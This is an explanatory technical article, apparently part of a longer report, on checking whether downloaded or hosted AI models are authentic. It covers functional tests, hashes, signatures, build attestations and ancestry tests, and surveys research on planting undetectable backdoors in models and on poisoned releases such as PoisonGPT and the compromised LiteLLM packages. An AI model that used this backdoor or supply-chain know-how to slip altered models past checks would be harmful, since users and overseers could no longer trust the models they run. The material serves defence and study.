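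A paired comparison requires running an authentic copy on the same questions. For a downloaded file, a user who has an authentic copy can compare hashes instead, which is quicker and far more sensitive. A paired comparison is more useful for a converted copy, whose hash is expected to differ from the original's, or for a hosted model, which the user cannot hash.

Even a genuine model does not always repeat its answers, so a few changed answers are weak evidence of a substitution. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice with the same command, and 1.31% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Changing the hardware or the program that ran the model raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

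A model's score can stay almost the same even when many of its answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (*Accuracy is Not All You Need*, 2024) found that most of the quantized models they tested stayed within 1 percentage point of the original's accuracy, but that up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. Models usually choose their correct answers by a wider margin than their incorrect ones, so quantization changes a larger share of the incorrect answers. Some of these become correct and offset the correct answers that become incorrect.

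Differences in the test can also change scores by more than the gap between the models. Zhuang and colleagues asked four models MMLU questions in three different layouts, and each model's scores varied by 2 to 10 points. They used only 50 questions per layout, so the range is uncertain. But a buyer who compares a model's score with a published one needs to use the same prompt, or a harmless difference in layout could look like a substitution.

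Many published rankings contain gaps too small to be statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a program for comparing test results, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant.

### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

So far, the tester has chosen questions at random. A more skilful tester might search for suspicious inputs or examine the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases neither approach can work.

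"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has a secret key, which it can use to make a tiny change to any application so that the model approves it.

The broadest result concerns testers who can only send inputs and read the outputs. For any classifier, a dishonest trainer can make a backdoored version such that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the two differ. "Efficient" means that the time the tester needs does not grow too quickly as the problem gets larger. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

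The proof shows that a tester who could find an input that activates the backdoor without the secret key could also forge a digital signature. This version does not hide the backdoor's extra machinery, so someone who examined the weights might notice it, but they still could not find an input that activates it.

The other result covers testers who can see all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is stronger because these testers can do everything the others can and more. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. For one type, the proof assumes that some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of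 problem. For the other type, the proof assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern involving only a few of many noisy measurements, a problem called sparse PCA.

In these networks, the trainer uses the correct program and data but tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who checked the program and data would find nothing wrong.

These results do not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that today's large language models contain any. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that the secret key in the lattice-based version gives its owner more power than other people have. Someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger manipulations of the model.

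Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the trainer of a deeper network can plant a backdoor that lets them find very different inputs the model treats as almost the same. Nobody else can find such inputs efficiently. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. However, the proof only covers networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers and greatly compresses the input, and it also restricts the later layers.

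The same secret could help to identify a model if the trainer revealed a pair of inputs that only the trainer could have found. Anyone could check the pair with two queries. An unrelated model would almost never pass, so this functional test would have an excellent likelihood ratio. But the secret depends on the first layer, so a copy with altered later layers could also pass. Passing would be evidence of who trained the original, but not that the file was unchanged.

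Other researchers have tried to extend the 2022 results to more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method, as long as the trainer then obfuscates the model by scrambling its program without changing what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, partly because even honestly trained models would have to contain scrambled programs.

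Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, studied trained image classifiers of kinds that people use. They proved, under the sparse PCA assumption, that no efficient tester can reliably distinguish their backdoored model from a clean model with random noise added to its weights. Three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing.

The backdoor reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If the original model scored 95%, detecting the smallest of these drops would take about 3,800 test images for each model, and detecting the largest about 180. "Undetectable" in the proof means only that inspecting the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor. A buyer who knew the original model's score might notice the drop with an ordinary benchmark.

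*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends the idea to modern networks, but acknowledges that it lacks a full proof for testers who can see the weights. Such a proof would probably need a mathematical description of what trained weights normally look like, which nobody has.

Defence may be easier if the defender only has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analysed this as a game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. They also proved that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence exists for a much broader class, roughly all programs of reasonable size.

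Despite these proofs, a user can still detect a substitute by comparing it with a reference copy. The tester in the proofs sees only one model and has to decide whether it came from an honest or a dishonest process. A user with the authentic file can compare hashes instead, because planting a backdoor in that file changes its bytes and therefore its hash. The comparison doesn't help if the original trainer planted the backdoor, since the reference copy then contains it too.

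### Thompson's compiler

Programmers had encountered a similar problem decades earlier. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a compiler altered by the Unix developer Ken Thompson. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. Thompson's version added a secret password to the Unix login program whenever it compiled that program. It also recognised the compiler's own source code and put both alterations into every new compiler it produced.

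Thompson could then remove the alterations from the source code. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but the programs would still contain the secret password. Ordinary tests would not reveal it either, because the login program would still accept the right passwords and a tester would have to guess the secret one.

Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" concludes that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Almost nobody can follow this literally, since even a programmer who writes all their own code uses somebody else's compiler and processor. Thompson suggested, more practically, that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it contains nothing malicious.

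In a later reply, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler showed that users can do better than this if they have an independent point of comparison, in this case a second, trusted compiler. The user compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final program is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler matches its source code. Wheeler notes that the method can also reveal some accidental compiler faults.

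This check works because compiling the same source code in the same way can produce exactly the same bytes. Retraining a large model usually doesn't, and few users could afford to try. Model users therefore need a reference copy from the publisher more than users of compiled software do.

### What functional tests are good for

Testing finds large differences between models much more easily than small ones. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 scored 62.76% on MMLU, over 15 points below the 70-billion-parameter version. The formula that gave 247,000 questions for the FP8 copy gives about 134 questions per model for this pair. A short test would easily catch a seller who delivered the small model in place of the large one, as long as the small model itself answered the questions.

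Tests also find faults that a hash comparison cannot. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 17.70% on average, compared with 57.15% for the original. The cause appeared to be a bug in vLLM, the program running the model, because the same copy did much better in Transformers. About 20 questions would have been enough to show that something was badly wrong, but a hash check would have confirmed that the file was intact. A bad score alone therefore doesn't prove substitution, since a bug in the program running the model can also cause one.

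Testers can improve their odds of finding an altered answer by choosing questions well. *PoisonGPT*'s false answer about the moon landing would affect very few questions in a general quiz. If it affected 1 in 50 questions about space exploration, a set of 149 such questions would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A school that planned to use the model for history lessons would therefore learn more from a test on its own syllabus than from a much longer general benchmark.

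A test for general decline can leave out questions that the original model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B each of the 12,032 questions in another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, ten times, with some randomness in its answers. It got 5,604 of them either right every time or wrong every time. Removing these questions nearly halved the test but kept most of the questions on which two compressed versions differed from the original. This shortcut is less suitable for finding a backdoor, which may affect a question that the original always answers correctly.

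The maker of a substitute model can train it on a public benchmark until it scores as well as the original. Cai and colleagues point out that the seller of a hosted model can also recognise familiar test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Secret new questions, worded in varied ways and mixed with ordinary requests, make both tricks harder. The questions stay secret if the tester runs a downloaded model offline, but a hosted service receives them on first use, so anyone testing one needs to keep writing new questions.

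## Checking the bytes and who published them

Comparing a file with a trusted record can catch a substitute that passes every functional test. The hard part is getting a record that the attacker could not also change. The table lists the usual checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass shows | What the user has to trust | A swap that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision pin | The server accepted a request for one exact version | The server, to send the right files | A version that was already bad when the user pinned it |
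| Hash | The file has the bytes that somebody recorded earlier | The source of the recorded hash | A substitute whose hash the attacker supplied |
| Lock file with hashes | Every package has the bytes it had when the user created the lock file | The packages available on that day | A malicious release that the user adopts in an update |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key or account approved the bytes | That the holder is honest and still controls the key or account | A malicious release signed with a hijacked account |
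| Build record | A certain process built the artifact from a certain source | The build system | Malicious code in the expected source or build process |
| Transparency log | The signature is on public record | Somebody to watch the log | A malicious release that nobody questions |

The stronger checks do not replace the weaker ones. For example, a genuine signature stays valid on an old version with a known security flaw, so a user who checks only signatures could still receive that version.

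### Pins, hashes and lock files

A revision pin protects a build when someone moves a label to different code. In March 2026, attackers moved 75 of the 76 tags of trivy-action to malicious code, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. Trivy-action is an add-on that runs the security scanner Trivy during automated builds. Builds that requested one of those tags received the attackers' code, while builds that requested an earlier commit by its identifier still received the old code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the malicious LiteLLM versions published that month probably originated from the Trivy dependency in LiteLLM's own build system.

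Pinning a version keeps it in place even if that version is bad. A pin also only specifies which version to request, and a program that downloads files over the web usually relies on the server to send the right ones.

A hash lets users check a download without trusting the server, because their own computer calculates the hash from the files that arrived. A published hash on the same page as the file detects little more than a damaged download, since an attacker who replaces one can usually replace the other. A hash from a separate source is more useful because an attacker would have to change files in two places. For example, someone who downloads a model from a mirror (a copy on another server) can compare its hash with the one on the publisher's own site.

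Many users record the hash of the first copy they download and compare later copies with it. This detects any later change, but not a substitution made before the first download.

A lock file applies the same method to every package an application needs, including indirect dependencies. It lists an exact version and hash for each one, and an installer that enforces the hashes rejects any file that differs. In the 2022 torchtriton attack, a lock file with the hash of PyTorch's own torchtriton package would have blocked the attacker's package of the same name.

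In the agent-framework attack, the attacker published version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026. A company running an automatic build ten minutes later would have installed the credential stealer if its settings asked for "1.26.0 or later", but would have received Microsoft's genuine release if it had pinned 1.26.0. After the attack, StepSecurity advised pinning that earlier version, according to Help Net Security.

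IT-Administrator, by contrast, wrote that lock files would not have helped, because both malicious versions came from the genuine publisher's account. This is true for a company that created or updated its lock file while a malicious version was available, since the file would have recorded that version and its hash. A company that installed from a lock file created earlier was safe. Lock files therefore protect routine builds and concentrate the risk in updates, which somebody can review.

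Pinning also protected LiteLLM customers in the March attack if they ran the official Docker image, which used pinned dependencies.

### Signatures

A signature lets a user check a new version whose hash they have never seen. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Traditionally, publishers kept the same private key for years, and anyone who stole it could sign malicious files.

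Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the usual steps:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. It is typically valid for only 10 minutes.
4. The program signs the artifact's hash with the private key, which it no longer needs afterwards.
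5. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, and receives proof that the log includes them.

The publisher distributes this evidence with the artifact, and users can check it offline, even after the certificate has expired.

A valid Sigstore signature shows only that somebody with an account signed the file. The makers of *PoisonGPT* could have validly signed their altered model with their own account. The user therefore has to state whose signature they expect. Sigstore's program for checking models asks for the expected account and its login service, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. The user should learn the right account from somewhere other than the model's download page, for the same reason as with a hash.

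After the March attack, LiteLLM published a guide to checking its container images. The guide's command downloaded the public key from the project's own repository, at the tag of the release the user was checking, so an attacker who controlled the repository could have replaced the key along with the release. By December 2026, the command in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) instead specified the exact release workflow that should have signed the image. A workflow is a file of instructions for an automated process, such as building and publishing a package.

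### Transparency logs

Rekor is a transparency log, a public list that people can add entries to but cannot remove entries from without detection. It combines the hashes of entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. Changing any entry would change that final hash. Proving that one entry is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 other hashes.

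The idea came from website security. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued website certificates. Engineers then created public logs so that website owners could look for certificates they had never requested. Similarly, a laboratory can search Rekor for models signed in its name without its permission. Meiklejohn and colleagues add that a log helps users confirm they have received the same version as everyone else, which makes it harder for a model hub to secretly give one customer an altered copy.

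A log does not block a malicious release, and it helps detect one only if somebody checks it. It also does not record how a file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher uploads one signed file to two registries, the signatures are identical. This matters less for a user who specifies the expected signer, because a stranger could upload another package called torchtriton but could not sign it as PyTorch without access to PyTorch's account or key.

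### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A model is usually a folder of files, and signing each file separately would leave the user with many signatures to check. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) formalised OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a way to sign the whole folder at once. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains the format. The signing program computes a hash for every file and lists the files' paths and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file, so the model's files don't change. Publishers can sign with Sigstore, company certificates or ordinary keys.

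To check a model, the user's program first confirms that the expected publisher signed the manifest. It then computes the hashes of the files on the user's disk and compares them with the list. Suppose a publisher signed a folder of four files and an attacker later tampered with it. The check might give these results, with each hash shortened to its first four characters:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the user's disk | Result |
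|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 3f9a | 3f9a | Match |
| model.safetensors | b27c | b27c | Match |
| chat_template.jinja | 5d44 | e913 | Changed |
| tokenizer.json | 81e0 | No file | Missing |
| helper.py | Not listed | 77af | Added |

Any one of the last three results should make the whole check fail. The attacker cannot hide the change by editing the manifest, because the signature would no longer match it. They could sign a new manifest with their own account, but a user who had specified the publisher's account would reject it.

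The manifest needs to list each file's path along with its hash. Otherwise, an attacker could swap the contents of two files without changing the set of hashes.

It is safer to treat any file not listed in the manifest as a failure, and to keep personal notes in another folder, than to ignore unlisted files. A check that ignored them would skip helper.py and pass if the other four files were intact. Loading programs look for some optional files by name, so an added chat template or adapter could change the model's behaviour even though every signed file was authentic.

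Signing only the weights leaves a similar gap. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) concluded that its attack through unsigned templates fails if the publisher signs the complete release and the user checks all of it when running the model.

Hashing a large model takes time. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed Llama-3.1-8B, a 30-gigabyte folder, in about 1.5 seconds and Llama-3.1-405B, at 2,276 gigabytes, in 32 minutes. Hashing and signing the smaller model was unusually fast because it fitted in the server's memory. At the speed measured for the larger one, it would have taken about 26 seconds. Checking the signature itself added only about 6 milliseconds.

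In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends that users check a model right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it. It also advises publishers to sign models as early as possible, since an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release.

### Build records and PyPI's attestations

A signature identifies who approved a file, and a build record also shows where the file came from. PyPI calls these records attestations and introduced them in November 2024 (PyPI, 2024), after dropping an older kind of signature that few publishers used and users often could not verify.

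Attestations depend on Trusted Publishing, which lets an approved automated system upload a package for its developers, so they do not need to store a long-lived upload key that somebody could steal. Trusted Publishing links a package to a machine identity, such as one release workflow in one GitHub repository (Trail of Bits, *Attestations*, 2024). According to Sigstore, projects that use Trusted Publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations by default.

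snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* gives the example of a Python package called packaging. Its attestation shows that the file came from the GitHub repository pypa/packaging, through a workflow called publish.yml. The lock-file format pylock.toml can record these details. If the publisher's details disappear or change in an update, the user has a reason to stop and investigate.

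This comparison works best against an attacker who uploads files directly to PyPI. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 had no matching release in the project's official repository, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. If LiteLLM's earlier releases had included attestations, a missing one would have been a useful warning. But the project adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack, so users had no earlier attestations to compare against.

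The agent-framework attacker also appears to have uploaded the package directly. It is unclear whether Microsoft's genuine version 1.26.0 had an attestation. If it did, the lack of one on 1.26.1 would have been a warning sign, but if not, the two versions would have looked the same in this respect.

An attestation would have helped much less in LiteLLM's October attack, because the attacker had taken over the project's own release process. The project was using Trusted Publishing by then, so the malicious package may well have had a valid attestation, though this is unconfirmed. The attestation would have correctly identified that release process as the package's source.

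### When the publisher's own systems sign the malware

LiteLLM acknowledged that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October. The company's precautions after the March attack included signing its container images. It had also restricted publishing to one account tied to a particular office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But it had relaxed that restriction earlier in the week of the malicious release so that two engineers could release bug fixes every day.

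LiteLLM's later analysis found that the attacker had entered with a master key, not through a software flaw as the team first suspected. Somebody had published a configuration file containing the key in May. The team noticed but never revoked the key, and the attacker used it in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*.

A signature check would have falsely reassured users, but the container image's build record named the wrong source repository. The attacker had redirected the release process to a look-alike, so the record listed Berri-AI/litellm instead of the genuine BerriAI/litellm. A person could easily miss the extra hyphen. A program would have rejected the image if it required an exact match, but not if it checked only that a record existed and had a valid signature.

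Users could also have found the added files by comparing the package with the public source code. The official source tag for version 1.107.0 was clean, and TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that the attacker had added three files to the installation package without changing the application's code. An attacker with enough access could have avoided both mismatches by putting the malware in the genuine repository, but anyone reading the source could then have seen it.

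A malicious package can even have a fully accurate build record. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* describes an attack on npm in which malicious packages had valid build records at Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used scale for the security of build processes. Sigstore had recorded the build correctly, but the build was part of the attack. In a second attack a week later, the attacker had stolen access tokens that could be used to forge valid records for other packages. SecureWorld also cites a VentureBeat report that 633 malicious npm package versions passed a check of their Sigstore records on 19 May 2026.

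Automatic signing can create the same problem on a smaller scale. GitHub signs commits that people make through its website and marks them "verified", so someone with a stolen login can produce "verified" commits. Shittu, Sadik and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github*, examined 16.1 million commits by 71,694 developers and found that most signed commits had this kind of signature. A signature made with a key on the developer's own computer would be harder to fake, but very few of the developers had ever made one. Of those who had, nearly half later stopped, though they remained active on the site.

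Signatures and build records are still useful after an attack. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that after someone compromised Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, attestations helped investigators trace the attacker's actions.

### Waiting before adopting a new release

If a publisher's account is compromised, a user can still avoid the malicious version by waiting, because many package attacks are short. LiteLLM's malicious releases in March stayed up for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM. Its October release and the malicious agent-framework versions each stayed up for less than three hours. A company that waited one day before installing any new release would have avoided all of them. Many users did not wait. The October package had about 49,000 recorded downloads, according to Wiz figures that The Vanguard USA reports.

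Waiting works partly because other people install the release first and discover the problem. In March, the malicious LiteLLM package was discovered because it crashed inside a code editor, so an attacker who had made fewer mistakes might have gone unnoticed for longer. But security companies also scan new releases without waiting for victims. Several detected the October package within six minutes of its publication, according to TecnoAndroid.

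A waiting period also depends on the registry acting on reports. PyPI has only one full-time safety engineer, supported by volunteers and outside reporters, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. PyPI (2025) says it handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day in 2025. Of more than 2,000 reports, about 160 or more took longer than a day, and the slowest took four days. These times start only when somebody reports a package, so malware that nobody recognises can outlast any waiting period.

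There is less evidence for models, but it suggests they may need a longer wait. One of the malicious models Düzgün found had been on Hugging Face since 22 November when he scanned it on the 26th, so a one-day wait would have let it through. The waiting period should also restart whenever a file changes, because the account behind that model replaced its chat template on the day of the scan.

The main drawback of waiting is that it delays security fixes. LiteLLM warns that attackers can use AI agents to study a public fix and work out how to exploit the flaw before users have updated. It plans to give organisations private access to its most urgent fixes before publishing them. A company without such access could wait several days before installing ordinary releases but install urgent fixes sooner, after comparing the new package with the last good version. Without a real review, an attacker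 could avoid the wait by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. Since March 2025, it has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), servers that download the models still do not check the signatures automatically, so somebody has to set up the check. One tool checks selected models before a program can start on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.

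Signing is much rarer on Hugging Face, where publishers can sign the commits that change a repository. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 showing that fewer than 2% of models used this option. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that only 20.2% of the signatures on Hugging Face were sound, compared with all of those on Docker Hub, which had its own signing tools. Even a sound signature on Hugging Face covers only one commit, and unsigned commits can come before or after it.

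These measurements are older than OMS, so they do not show how many publishers have adopted the new format. Sigstore designed its signing library so that Hugging Face and Kaggle could build it into their sites. It presented this as a possibility and gave no adoption rate for either site.

On PyPI, 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation, and more than 20% came through Trusted Publishing. The share using Trusted Publishing grew even as total uploads rose from 241,000 files in February 2024 to 377,000 in October 2025, according to PyPI (2025). Because most uploads still had no attestation, a missing one is suspicious only if the project normally provides it.

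Schorlemmer and colleagues found that registry rules had a large effect on how many publishers signed their packages, while news of major attacks had no measurable effect. Nearly all packages had signatures on Maven Central, the main Java registry, which requires them. The effect of registry rules supports a proposal by Meiklejohn and colleagues that model hubs should sign uploads by default. The hub could also serve as the login service, so publishers would have no extra step. However, a stolen hub login might then be enough to sign a malicious model, as with GitHub's automatic signatures. This is a practical concern because researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023.

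### Objections to model signing

Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge the objections that model signing is premature because the tools are still changing, and that it costs too much. Their timings mostly resolve the concern about computing costs, because hashing even the largest model took about half an hour, and users can save the result until the files change.

A more serious difficulty is that models change often and people combine them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each round of fine-tuning requires a new signature, and that a service may combine several models, adapters and templates while it is running. Each publisher can sign its own part, but the base model maker's signature does not cover the combination, so the company running the service has to check every part and sign or record the combination itself. A laboratory's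 signature also cannot verify a volunteer's quantized copy, a problem that Liu and Tsai examine.

CoSAI divides the work into three maturity levels:

| Level | What the publisher signs | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | The model's files | Whether the expected publisher approved these exact files |
| 2. Linked signatures | The files and their connection to earlier models or other components | Which signed base model a fine-tuned version came from |
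| 3. Structured records | Details of how the publisher made and tested the model | Whether the model meets the company's own rules |

Suppose a laboratory discovers a backdoor in a base model. At Level 1, a company can find exact copies of that model. At Level 2, the company can also find models fine-tuned from it, if their makers recorded the connection. At Level 3, the company could automatically reject models without a record of their training data.

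The higher levels depend on more people providing accurate information. A company that fine-tunes a base model cannot complete the chain if the base model's maker supplies no signature. CoSAI expects organisations at different levels to work together, so their tools will have to handle missing records. Accepting every incomplete record would make the check almost useless, while rejecting them all would exclude most models on Hugging Face today.

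A signature also does not prove that a record is true. If a publisher signs a statement that its model scored 90% on a safety test, the signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it. CoSAI leaves users to decide which publishers to trust and to withdraw that trust if a statement proves false. This makes publishers more accountable, but it may not help the first users who rely on a false statement.

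## Checking converted copies and files with no trusted hash

A publisher's signature covers exact bytes, so it cannot verify a converted copy of the model, even an honest one. Quantizing the model or merging an adapter into it changes the stored numbers, and therefore the hash. Moving weights from an old PyTorch file to safetensors can preserve every number, but the hash still changes because the new file has a different header and layout.

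A user who wants a converted copy has four options, from strongest to weakest: converting the signed original, repeating the conversion that the copy's publisher describes and comparing the results, relying on a signed record of the conversion, and inspecting the copy itself.

### Converting the original or repeating a conversion

In the first option, the user checks the signature on the original, converts it and records the hash of the result, which removes the volunteer from the supply chain. This requires a trustworthy conversion program and enough disk space for the original. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while a common 4-bit GGUF copy takes up 4.4. A company can convert the model once and sign the result with its own key for its staff. The converted file still needs its own tests.

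To repeat a conversion, the user needs to know the exact versions of the original and the conversion program, and all the program's settings. Some quantization methods also use sample text to decide which weights to store most accurately, so the user needs the same text. If the user's result and the published copy have the same hash, the copy is exactly what the stated conversion produces. Repeating the conversion also gives the user a trustworthy copy of their own, so the method is most useful for checking a file already in use, or for one person to check a file on behalf of many others.

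A mismatch is harder to interpret because a genuine copy can also fail the hash comparison. Liu and Tsai converted the same file on two kinds of processor and got different bytes. The user can compare the two converted files tensor by tensor. If both conversions used the same method, most stored values should be identical, and large or widespread differences need an explanation.

### Signed records of a conversion

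A signed conversion record would spare most users this work. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that includes hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the conversion program. For each layer, the record also gives the largest difference between the original and quantized weights and the mean squared difference. A user could check the first hash against the laboratory's signed model and the second against the downloaded copy, and reject the copy if a layer's differences were unusually large.

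A dishonest converter could still sign a false record, so somebody should recalculate the errors instead of just reading them. Even the illustrative error figures in Sharif's example cannot both be right. The largest difference is 0.0012, so the average squared difference cannot exceed 0.0012², or 0.00000144, but the example gives 0.00003, about 20 times as much. The record also links the copy only to the original weights, so it doesn't show whether the chat template came from the laboratory.

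Sharif's proposal is an internet draft that expires on 2 October 2026, not an adopted standard. Today, users usually find Hugging Face's "base model" label, in which the uploader names the original. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a report on a tool for tracing a model's ancestry, point out that the label is optional and nobody verifies it. They cite a study in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent.

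### Comparing a copy with the original

Without a trustworthy record, the user can compare the copy with the signed original part by part. The right comparison depends on the part.

| Part | Expected result for an honest copy |
|---|---|
| Weights after a change of format only | Every number is identical |
| Weights after quantization | Every number is within the rounding step of the original |
| Settings that affect the calculation | Identical values |
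| Tokenizer | The same tokens with the same numbers, and the same rules for splitting text |
| Chat template | Identical text |
| Rest of the file | Nothing except the header and any standard padding |

The user first has to match the tensors, since GGUF names them differently than the original does. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the converter also reorders the rows of some attention matrices in Llama-type models. A program that did not account for this reordering would report large differences in a legitimate copy.

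The template and tokenizer need an exact comparison, using the versions in the downloaded file instead of those on the model's web page. A difference may be harmless, because volunteers often correct faulty templates, but templates are short enough for a person to read every changed line.

The last row of the table covers hidden data. A program can use the file's header to calculate where each tensor ends. Any unexplained bytes between the tensors or after the last one are suspicious. This check would have exposed the malware in two of the five models that Düzgün found.

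### A rounding example

Quantization programs usually split the weights into small blocks and give each block its own step size. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.35, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.26, and a simple 4-bit method stores each one as a whole number from −7 to 7. The largest weight has to fit in that range, so the step is 0.35 / 7 = 0.05. The program divides each weight by 0.05 and rounds to the nearest whole number.

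| Original weight | Stored number | Value the model uses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| −0.12 | −2 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.26 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With this method, rounding alone never changes a weight by more than half a step, or 0.025. If the copy had 0.15 in the last row, the difference would be 0.11, and the user would know that something other than rounding had changed the weight. The user should calculate the step from the original weights, because using the step stored in the copy would let an altered block with larger steps pass.

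Some real methods do not always round to the nearest value, because rounding a few weights the other way can make the layer as a whole more accurate. To avoid rejecting genuine copies, the user then has to allow differences of almost a full step. In the example, −0.12 could become −0.10 or −0.15, 0.07 could become 0.05 or 0.10, and 0.26 could become 0.25 or 0.30, so eight versions of the block would pass.

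A copy within the tolerance may still behave differently from the original, because these small differences can add up. Suppose a layer adds 4,096 weights with a step of 0.05, each multiplied by an input of 1. Rounding to the nearest value typically changes the total by about 0.9, because most of the errors cancel. Rounding every weight upwards changes it by about 100, even though every weight is still within a step of the original. The user could detect this crude case by checking that the average error is close to zero, but other combinations of small errors could average out and still change the output for certain inputs.

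### Tests of ancestry

Fine-tuning may change a model's weights by more than any rounding step would, but an ancestry test can still show whether the result comes from the model on its label. The test works because training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning and quantization usually leave much of the original pattern of weights in place.

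Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads samples from the same positions in two models and measures how similar they are. On one measure, a score of 1 means the samples have the same pattern and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. A 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. For a model of this size, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes and takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection.

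The tests used models whose parents were known from the publishers' own documents. The tool picked the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Zero in 107 is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

The tool can also check the recipe of a merged model. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the tool can estimate each parent's share from the samples. Monarch-7B's published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the user has to supply a list of possible parents, and the estimates are misleading if the real parents are not on it.

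Someone trying to disguise a model can reorder its neurons, which changes the position of many weights without changing the outputs. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a score that reordering does not affect. They multiply the matrices in each block of the model together, remove a pattern that even separately trained models share, and compare what is left. Against the original Llama-2-7B, a chat version scored 0.995, the fine-tuned model Vicuna 0.996, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, 0.336. Seven separately trained models of the same shape scored 0.0004 or less.

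The gap is large, but with only seven unrelated models for comparison, the method guarantees only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight. The score also cannot show which of two related models came first.

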